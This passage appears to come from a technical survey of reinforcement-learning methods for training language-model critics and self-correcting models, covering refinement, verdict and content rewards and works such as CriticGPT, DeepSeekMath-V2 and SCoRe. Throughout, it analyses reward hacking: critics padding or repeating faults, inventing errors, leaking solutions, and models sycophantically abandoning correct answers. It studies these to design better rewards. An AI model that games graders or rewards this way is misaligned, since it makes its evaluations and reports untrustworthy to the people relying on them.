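Xi and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH with parts of the method removed. The full method reached 48.6% correct answers. Skipping the first phase, so that the critic trained on both rewards from the start, gave 47.6%. Removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second phase gave 47.3%, and CTRL, which never uses a verdict reward, gave 46.1%. Rewarding the verdict seems useful, but the separate first phase adds only about one percentage point.

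One of the comparisons gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Replacing r_refine with the improvement reward in the second phase lowered the result by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. The training algorithm, RLOO, subtracts from each critique's reward the average reward of the other critiques in its group. If each group contains critiques of the same answer, as is usual, the two rewards are equivalent and the differences are due to chance. Chance could easily explain Critique-RL's 0.8-point lead over CTRL on AQuA, but probably not its leads of 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K.

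### Better verdicts without better revisions

Before designing their method in *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones also gives good advice. They fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then tested both models on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

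| | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are correct | 14.4% | 49.2% |
| Correct verdicts before imitation | 51.8% | 71.5% |
| Correct verdicts after imitation | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Correct answers using critiques from before imitation | 14.5% | 52.1% |
| Correct answers using critiques from after imitation | 15.0% | 51.4% |

Imitation made the verdicts much more accurate but had almost no effect on the revised answers. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning, and that their advice was vague or merely restated the problem. Qwen's 29-point gain may also overstate how much its judgment improved. If the tested answers were wrong as often as Qwen's first answers, a critic that rejected all of them would have been right about 86% of the time. Half of the DeepSeek model's answers were correct, so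 this objection doesn't apply to it, and its revisions didn't improve either.

RefCritic then trains the critic with GRPO on the reward

R = r_verdict + λ · (share of eight revisions that are correct)

where the second term counts only if the first answer is wrong and the critic rejects it. A correct approval therefore earns 1, and a correct rejection earns between 1 and 2 when λ = 1. Nothing depends on what happens to a correct answer after a mistaken objection, but such an objection already loses the verdict reward. Once all eight critiques of a wrong answer reject it, they all earn the same verdict reward, and GRPO compares them only by the revisions they lead to.

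Because revisions take a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues first trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then for another 300 with λ = 1. They also trained a Qwen critic with λ = 0 throughout to find out what the revisions contributed. When the critic is in use, the answering model revises an answer only if the critic rejects it.

| Correct answers after critique (Qwen2.5-14B) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
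|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The continued verdict reward accounts for most of the gain over imitation, 4.6 to 7.0 points. The refinement reward adds another 1.3 to 2.1 points. With the DeepSeek model, moving to λ = 1 raised the result on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but did not improve results on the other two benchmarks. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences this small are uncertain.

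Rewarding correct verdicts improved the answers, which is somewhat surprising because imitating critiques with correct verdicts did not. More accurate verdicts protect correct answers, since the answering model doesn't change answers that the critique approves. The critiques also grew during reinforcement learning, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for Qwen, and the extra analysis may have made the advice more specific. So a critic rewarded for its verdicts can learn more than how to judge correctness, at least in mathematics, where judging a solution often means finding the error.

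*ProCrit* (2026) combines the rewards in a similar way for detecting sarcasm in posts with images. After supervised fine-tuning, its critic earns rewards for correct formatting, for scoring right answers high and wrong ones low, and for feedback that improves a revision. The feedback reward is zero when the feedback has no visible benefit, which is meant to discourage generic comments.

### When criticism changes correct answers

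The refinement reward also depends on how the answering model responds to criticism. A model that changes its answer whenever the critic objects will turn many correct answers into wrong ones, and the critic can then get more reward by objecting less. If the answering model ignores criticism, all critiques get about the same reward and the critic learns little.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the answering model, using fixed templates instead of a critic. The templates opposed the first answer, supported it or neutrally asked for another check. None contained any information about the problem, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The researchers call a change from a wrong answer to a right one correction, and the reverse sycophancy.

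Supervised fine-tuning tended to raise both corrections and sycophancy. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on biomedical questions, corrections rose from 0% to 1.16% of all questions and sycophancy from 1.16% to 2.91%. The strongest version of fine-tuning tested produced more sycophancy than correction. The pattern has exceptions, such as the 9-billion-parameter model, which improved on both measures on the same questions. But it resembles the result for CTRL's critic, where the imitation stage increased repaired and spoiled programs equally. Imitation seems to be better at teaching models to make changes than at teaching them when a change is justified.

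Rewarding a correct final answer barely helped. Averaged over three science benchmarks, it raised the 9-billion-parameter model's corrections from 2.78% to 3.89% and its sycophancy from 2.68% to 3.72%. ReCrit replaces this reward with one that depends on both answers:

| First answer, then second | Final-answer reward | ReCrit's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0.6 |
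| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | −0.1 |

The new reward works only because each training group contains different first answers to the same question. If a group contained one attempt of each kind, the average reward would be 0.125. The attempt that abandoned a right answer would fall 1.125 below this average and the one that stayed wrong only 0.225 below, whereas the final-answer reward scores them equally. If all attempts shared one first answer, GRPO's normalization would make the two rewards equivalent, for the same reason that it cancels unequal penalties in verdict rewards. To use ReCrit's reward for a critic, a developer would therefore have to include critiques of different answers in each group, or skip dividing by the standard deviation.

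The reward also gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly at first, since correcting a wrong answer brings a higher reward than being right twice. ReCrit limits this by training mainly on the second answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's first answers became slightly less accurate, but the larger model's did not.

With a reward for the transition between answers, corrections reached 7.54% and sycophancy 3.33%. Adjusting the weights and concentrating training on the second answer raised corrections to 8.11% and lowered sycophancy to 1.68%. The complete system adds a separately trained model that reads the exchange and chooses the final answer. This raised corrections to 13.54% but also raised sycophancy to 4.58%. On every benchmark, the complete system abandons more right answers than the untrained model does, but it performs better overall because it corrects many more wrong ones.

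### Answers that no program can check

When a request has no known correct answer, the refinement reward can rely on another model's judgment of whether a revision is better. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), Yu, Xiang and colleagues had the answering model write five revisions for each critique, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each revision with the original answer in both orders. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critique's utility is the average of the ten scores.

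Their method, RCO, doesn't sample new critiques during training. It scores four critiques of each answer once, then trains the critic to give critique c the probability

p*(c) = p(c) · exp( U(c) / β ) / Z

where p(c) is its probability under the original critic, U(c) is its utility, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing average utility minus the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.9 would become e^((0.9 − 0.4)/0.5), or about 2.7, times as likely relative to one with a utility of 0.4.

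Yu, Xiang and colleagues compared RCO with a method in which the same judge reads two critiques and picks the better one, and the critic learns from these choices by DPO. They tested both methods on five starting critics and measured utility with GPT-4 on new requests. RCO raised utility by 8 to 15 points on a scale of 100, while training on preferences between critiques changed it by −3 to +10 points. For a Llama 3 critic with 8 billion parameters, utility was 75.8 before training, 72.9 after training on preferences between critiques and 84.3 after RCO. This measure favors RCO, which trains directly for utility, but they also found that RCO led to more correct answers on benchmarks for mathematics, code and factual questions. A judge can apparently recognize a better answer more reliably than it can predict which critique will produce one.

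The drawback is that the critic learns the judge's preferences. If the judge scores longer answers higher, advice to add detail will get a high utility even when the detail isn't useful. GPT-4 may share some of these preferences, so using it for the evaluation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A better revision also doesn't prove that the critique caused the improvement. The answering model might have found the mistake because it had a second try. Xi and colleagues took 600 critiques from their trained critic that preceded the repair of a wrong answer, and had GPT-4o check them against the reference solutions. GPT-4o rated 96.2% as having the right verdict and 93.3% as high quality. The 3.8% that misjudged the answer would still have earned the full refinement reward, and that share could well be higher earlier in training.

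Comparing several critiques of the same answer removes some of this luck on average, because an answering model that would have repaired the answer anyway does so for all of them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by giving a judge the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. The judge gives a high score only if the critique identifies a real weakness, the revision follows the advice and the criticized aspect improves. The reward then depends on how well the judge can trace the cause of a change, which is harder than comparing two answers.

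### Critics that supply the solution

A capable critic can earn the refinement reward most easily by solving the problem for the answering model. If the critique of the substring program contains a working program, the answering model only has to copy it. The reward then measures how well the critic solves problems, and the critic will be of little use on problems it can't solve. A person reading such a critique might also learn nothing about the original mistake.

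The studies of critics discussed here take only limited precautions against critics giving away the solution. Xie and colleagues instruct the critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this, and they report no test of whether the critic complied. Xi and colleagues report no such test either. Tang and colleagues used rules to remove from their imitation data critiques that risked giving away the solution, but they describe no such check for the reinforcement stage, when the incentive to give solutions away is strongest. However, their answering model receives only the critic's suggestions, not its long analysis, so it can't copy a solution from the analysis.

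Some of CTRL's results are indirect evidence about whether its critic gives away whole solutions. Programs revised with its critiques were less similar to the originals than programs revised with the untrained model's critiques (0.313 compared with 0.482, where 1 means identical). That could mean that the critic gives away solutions, or only that it recommends a different approach, as in the substring example. The experiment with GPT-4o is evidence against the first explanation. The critic's starting model solves 7.88% of CodeContests problems on its first try and GPT-4o solves 20.61%, yet the critic helped GPT-4o repair programs for a further 4.97%. It seems unlikely that the critic could have written correct programs for all of those problems itself, though training may have improved its ability to solve them.

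Researchers who train tutoring models face the same problem and address it through the reward. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a tutor earns a reward for how often a simulated student solves the problem after their conversation, plus λ times a teaching-quality score from several judge models. The researchers expect a tutor trained with λ = 0 to give away many answers. But a weighted sum still lets the tutor trade one goal for the other. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) therefore sets conditions the tutor must meet. A judge model reads what the student saw, and the conversation fails if the tutor states anything false, gives the solution, or leaves only trivial work to do.

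*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily, and uses a numerical check to penalize rewrites that contain the answer. The check uses a judge model to measure the perplexity of the correct answer before and after the rewrite. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so if the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.05 to 0.5, its perplexity falls from 20 to 2, a ratio of 10. The rewrite receives a fixed penalty if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

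For a critic, the check would compare the judge model's perplexity on the correct answer before and after it reads the critique. The threshold would be hard to choose, because a good critique should also make the correct answer easier to predict. For example, pointing out that the program counts some substrings twice makes the right total more likely without stating it. For code, the check would also need many reference programs, since a critique could reveal a correct program that differs greatly from any single reference.

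## Rewarding what the critique says

A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, so a right verdict is weak evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often a right verdict comes with a poor critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with a person's critique of the same pair of answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer, its critique failed this comparison 34% of the time. The figure was 26% for Gemini and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with a verdict reward. The comparison is strict, since a judge may find a real fault that the person didn't mention. In mathematics, by contrast, models almost never reached a correct final answer through invalid reasoning, because such answers are hard to guess.

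Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example of a request for short advertisements for a product called Tips. An expert preferred the second of two answers because the first never used the product's name and broke the 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it praised the emojis and a heading that promised "Under 100 Characters", and it never checked the length. The stronger model o3 noticed both the missing name and the broken limit.

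A refinement reward can penalize empty reasons like these, but it requires a revised answer and a way to check it. A content reward scores the text of the critique directly. Developers have based it on people's preferences between critiques, on a second model's check of the listed faults, and on similarity to critiques that people wrote.

### People's preferences between critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic for code from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They wanted to reward it for critiques that people prefer, but the contractors they paid to review code often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique has missed something important. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant the bugs themselves:

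1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.
2. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. Separate ratings from 1 to 7 record whether each critique includes the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or contains a trivial complaint (a nitpick) or an invented bug.
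3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic against the reward model.

A planted bug gives the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on any other question. Critics trained only on unaltered programs got much lower grades from GPT-4, probably because the rankings used to train their reward model were less consistent.

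One of CriticGPT's published critiques concerns a function that should open files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's path begins with that text, so it would also open a file in a directory called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT identified this weakness, but it also suggested that opening files only for reading could make the function insecure, which overstates a minor point. Contractors rank whole critiques, so the preference reward depends on how they weigh the first comment against the second.

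After PPO, CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on bugs that had occurred naturally. McAleese and colleagues added a search that adjusts this balance without further training. The search forces the critic to quote another passage of the program and comment on it, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

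reward model's score + w × number of quoted passages

If a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4, then with w = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the shorter critique ranks higher. With w = 0.3 the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more false or trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data for the model whose answers the critic reviews.

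CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did working alone. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When contractors didn't know the source of the critiques, they preferred model-written ones to human ones more than 80% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the critique training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs.

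The advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, all of which a person had already found once:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

In the teams, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's own rate of such claims "still quite high".

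CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

But critiques that help people find planted bugs may not help them recognize correct code. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly improve their choices. This test had an objective answer, whereas the preference results depend on contractors' opinions of the critiques.

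CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its reward model was trained on contractors' rankings of critiques, mostly of programs with planted bugs, so it gave little reward for reporting other kinds of error.

### Checking whether the faults exist

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference, so its critic has to examine the argument. In DeepSeek's system for writing and checking proofs, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe, the critic is called a verifier. It summarizes the problems it finds and gives the proof a score s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the verifier trained with GRPO on the reward

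R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the expert's score and R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward. But it earns the full reward for giving 0 because of an error that doesn't exist.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification, in which another model reads the problem, the proof and the critique. This meta-verifier decides whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts first graded critiques by the original verifier, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned by reinforcement to predict their grades. The verifier's reward then became

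R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. If the verifier gives the right score for an invented error, and the meta-verifier notices, the reward is now 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Had the researchers averaged the last two factors instead, the invented error would still have earned 0.5.

The two factors catch different mistakes. The meta-verifier can reject a problem that doesn't exist, while the expert's score usually reveals a serious problem that the verifier missed. If a proof has two fatal errors, the verifier can still miss one without penalty, because finding either one justifies a score of 0.

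With meta-verification, the average grade for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these grades and also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Measuring how much would require new grades from experts.

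The verifier started from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code, and it went on to reinforcement learning without first imitating critiques. What the paper calls "cold start" data are expert-scored proofs for that reinforcement learning. The experts' judgments of critiques were used to train the meta-verifier instead.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, another case of the generation–verification gap. They used this to label new proofs without experts. The verifier writes several critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times and accepts a critique by majority vote. If enough of the lowest-scoring critiques pass, their score becomes the proof's label. If no critique contains a confirmed problem, the label is 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or dropped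 from the dataset. This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that it agreed well with expert judgment.

Voting can't remove a mistake that the meta-verifier makes every time, such as accepting a certain kind of invented gap. The mistake then affects both the label and the content reward, so neither can correct the other.

A meta-verifier also seems to need training or a reference. The researchers behind *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labeled 49 critiques of answer pairs as sound or flawed, then tested how well untrained models could reproduce the labels:

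| Model | Judging the critique directly | Comparing its main points with a human critique (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o mini probably approved most critiques, including the flawed ones. The sample is so small that each critique counts for two percentage points, but the human reference raised every model's score by at least 18 points.

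### Comparing a critique with a person's

The same researchers turned this comparison into a reward and called their method RM-NLHF. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the judge's critique and from a person's critique of the same two answers. Precision is the share of the judge's points that match one of the person's, and recall is the share of the person's points that the judge also makes. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The judge's reward is

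- −1 if the format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ · b if the verdict is right,

where b is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus because the critique behind it is nearly always flawed too. When the researchers gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, the judge's accuracy fell and the rewards stopped improving later in training.

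Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples came with a human critique. For the rest, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the question, the answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from the examples with human critiques and keeps learning throughout the judge's training, because the judge's critiques change as it trains. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge averaged 61.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks when it could receive a bonus only on the examples with human critiques. Adding a fixed MetaRM for the other examples raised this to 62.7%, and updating MetaRM during training raised it to 63.6%.

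The verdict labels still mattered. When MetaRM alone determined the reward on examples without human critiques, the Llama judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better overall without the labels, so the harm depends on the judge, but the developers could not have detected it from the reward.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% with a verdict reward alone and 63.4% with the content reward added. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote programs using only changes suggested in the critiques, 87.2% passed the tests of HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. With critiques from the judge trained on verdicts alone, 82.3% passed.

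The gain in accuracy may not carry over to other models. *EnGRICH* reran both methods on 60,000 examples, 12,000 of them with human critiques. Adding RM-NLHF's content reward raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 66.3% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but lowered it from 67.4% to 67.2% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge.

### Padded and repeated faults

The first version of RM-NLHF's content reward used recall alone, and the judge learned to list more and more faults. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 penalizes such padding because every unmatched point lowers precision. During longer training with F1 and MetaRM, however, the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its critiques became extremely long, the content reward rose and the verdict reward fell. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 mini to look for repeated arguments before measuring similarity.

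Two other methods avoid giving credit for repetition. Wang and colleagues match each of the judge's reasons to at most one of the person's, and vice versa, which also prevents one broad complaint from counting as several specific ones. Their content reward is average precision. They calculate the precision at each matched reason in the judge's list, add these values and divide by the number of reasons the person gave. If the person gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. They multiply the content reward by the verdict reward, so a correct verdict with no matching reason earns nothing.

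*EnGRICH* starts from a list of key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. A model trained on human critiques writes this list, and another model marks each key point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e misstated points, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

which gives twice the penalty for a misstated point as for a missing one. Repeating a point doesn't help because each key point counts only once.

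These two rewards leave a different opening. Suppose a person made four points about two answers, and the key points in *EnGRICH* are the same four. The table shows how the scores would treat several critiques that reach the right verdict:

| Critique | Recall | F1 | Average precision | Key-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the person's points | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The same two, then 18 guesses, the last of which matches a third point | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
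| The same two, then 6 invented faults | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The same two, then 6 invented faults, then both real points three more times | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Of the four scores, only F1 penalizes the 18 guesses, but repetition lifts the last critique above RM-NLHF's threshold of 0.5 if GPT-5 mini counts every copy as a match. The other three scores ignore the copies, but they also ignore invented faults at the end of the list, so guessing can only help. Wang and colleagues limit the judge to a fixed number of reasons during evaluation but not during training. *EnGRICH* reports that its critiques were about as long as those of other methods, which suggests that its judge hadn't learned to pad them. But the judge had made only one pass over the training data, and the repetition under F1 appeared only late in training.

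Both methods improved the critiques. Wang and colleagues' judge reproduced a smaller share of people's reasons after training on verdicts alone, while their combined reward raised the share from 25% to 37%. When *EnGRICH* removed the content reward from its Gemma judge's training, the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5, which played no part in the reward, assessed the critiques' reliability, so the result is less circular than DeepSeek's grades from its own meta-verifier. The measure still favours critiques that resemble human ones over those that find real faults people didn't mention.

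The judge can also invent a fault that resembles a human point but misdescribes the answers. *RightDiff* (2026) therefore instructs the scoring model to check each of the judge's points against the two answers first. A point that misquotes an answer or describes something absent from it gets no credit, even if it closely matches the reference. This makes scoring harder, because the model has to verify facts as well as compare lists.

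How a reward combines its criteria also affects how much a critic loses for inventing a fault. One of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* averages six scores, for whether a critique is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. A critique of an invented fault could score zero for faithfulness but well on the other five, and so lose only about a sixth of the maximum reward. Multiplying by a separate faithfulness score, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, would reduce the reward to zero.

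All these fixes depend on another model to rank critiques, match arguments or check facts. The critic is exposed to that model's mistakes many thousands of times during training, and it can learn to exploit any that raise its reward.

### What imitation and the KL penalty can do

Training the critic to imitate concise, accurate critiques could make invented or repeated faults rare at the start of reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning samples so many critiques that rare behaviour still appears. RM-NLHF's main run sampled about 2.5 million critiques (1,200 steps, with 256 questions per step and eight critiques per question). If the starting model repeated itself excessively in one critique out of 10,000, the run would include about 250 such critiques.

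GRPO can strongly reinforce repetitive critiques that earn a bonus, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight critiques in a group have the right verdict and only the repetitive one earns the bonus, its advantage is +2.65, however small the bonus is. *EnGRICH* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of its content reward still affects the advantage.

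The KL penalty continues to act throughout training, but it has to be large enough. Take the exact solution that RCO uses, in which a critique's probability grows with exp(reward/β). Suppose that exploitative critiques earn 0.5 more than all others and start with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. Their share after ideal training would be:

| Strength of the KL penalty, β | Share of exploitative critiques |
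|---|---|
| 0.08 (DeepSeek-GRM) | 5% |
| 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*) | 96% |
| 0.001 (RM-NLHF) | almost 100% |

Real training stops before it reaches this solution, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the balance, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the weakest penalty would offer little protection if training continued long enough. But a stronger penalty also discourages good critiques that the starting model rarely writes.

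The penalty measures how unusual a critique is for the reference model, which may make repetition especially hard to prevent. Language models tend to give high probability to text they have just written, so once the critic has begun to copy an earlier criticism, the reference model would also give the rest of the copy high probability. A false claim in fluent, ordinary language can also be probable under the reference model.

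The experiments on content rewards provide little direct evidence about either safeguard. McAleese and colleagues compared training data, model sizes and search settings, starting CriticGPT from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of adding the meta-verifier. RM-NLHF varied the reward and MetaRM, and its judges began reinforcement learning without a separate stage of imitating critiques. To measure what the safeguards contribute, researchers would need to train otherwise identical critics with and without imitation, at several values of β, and have people count the invented, padded and repeated faults as training goes on.

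## Training one model to answer and to evaluate itself

Developers can also train one model both to answer questions and to assess its own answers. One advantage is lower memory use. Xu and colleagues, who trained such a model in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, estimate that it needs about half as much memory as an answering model plus a separate reward model of the same size. But sharing one set of weights creates problems.

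A model that misunderstands something while answering is likely to misunderstand it again while checking. In one printed solution, Xu and colleagues' model converts 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, then marks the step as correct. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, and a critic approves every correct answer but also approves a fifth of the wrong ones. About 8% of its approvals are then mistakes. If shared misunderstandings make it approve four-fifths of the wrong answers, that share rises to about 26%.

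As the model gets better at answering during training, its mistakes also change, so critiques of its old mistakes become less relevant.

Finally, the model can influence what it has to judge. If it is rewarded for correct verdicts on its own answers, it can write obviously wrong answers and reject them. It can also write answers that are easy to approve if the reward depends on its own approval.

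### Why copying corrections wasn't enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether imitation can teach a model to correct itself. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt a mathematics problem, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it try again. The model received no feedback and didn't have to write a critique, so only its changes showed how it had assessed its first attempt. In one example, from a model trained with their final method, the first attempt wrongly gives 1 as the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 is divided by 7. The second attempt first replaces 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, and gets the right answer, 3.

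The researchers built imitation examples in two ways. One used the model's own successful corrections, in which a wrong first attempt became right. The other paired a wrong solution with a correct solution to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Imitation examples | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
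|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones on the second attempt. Training on successful corrections increased this share, presumably because every example showed a change that corrected a wrong answer. In the last row, the model had stopped correcting its answers altogether. None of the four sets of examples made the second attempt more than 1.8 points better than the first.

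Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the fine-tuned models often learned to make no edits in their second attempt. Second, the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the model makes later. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but much worse at correcting its own current first attempts.

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts. It doesn't automatically prevent the collapse, since a model rewarded for a correct final answer can do well by making its first attempt as good as possible and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore uses two stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. This teaches the model to make real corrections, which other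 pipelines usually teach through imitation. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on mathematics and 9.1 points on code, compared with Gemini models without this training. These gains include undoing the harm that self-correction did before training. The model in the table scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempts than on its first. If the mathematics figure refers to that model, its second attempts after training scored about 4.4 points higher than its first.

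### Keeping the critiques current

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same mismatch in models that write out their critiques (*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*). They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model by imitation for three rounds, each time adding critiques of its latest mistakes to the training data. The model from each round then critiqued answers from all three models. The table gives each model's critique accuracy in percent, after a vote over eight samples.

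| Critic | Answers from round 1 | Answers from round 2 | Answers from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Round 2 | 26.9 | 25.4 | 19.2 |
| Round 3 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |

The round 3 critic did much better on the previous round's answers than on its own round's, which Bao and colleagues take as evidence of a mismatch. But all three critics did worst on the round 3 answers, and the round 3 critic did better on them than the other two. A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern. At least part of the drop therefore seems to come from the answers, probably because a better model leaves fewer easy mistakes to find.

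A second experiment is more convincing. Bao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning once with a fixed set of first answers and once with fresh first answers from the current model. Accuracy on test problems rose and then fell with fixed answers, but rose and then leveled off with fresh ones. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on fixed answers also got no practice at answering.

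The SCOP method begins with about 60,000 imitation examples. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the critiques with access to a reference solution. To filter critiques of wrong answers, the researchers have the same model use each critique to correct the answer eight times, and they keep the critique only if at least six corrections are right. If the first answer is correct, the smaller model learns to write that answer, the critique and the final answer. If the first answer is wrong, the loss excludes it, so the model learns to criticize the mistake without learning to make it.

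The reinforcement stage rewards each part of the output separately:

- The first answer earns 1 if it is correct.
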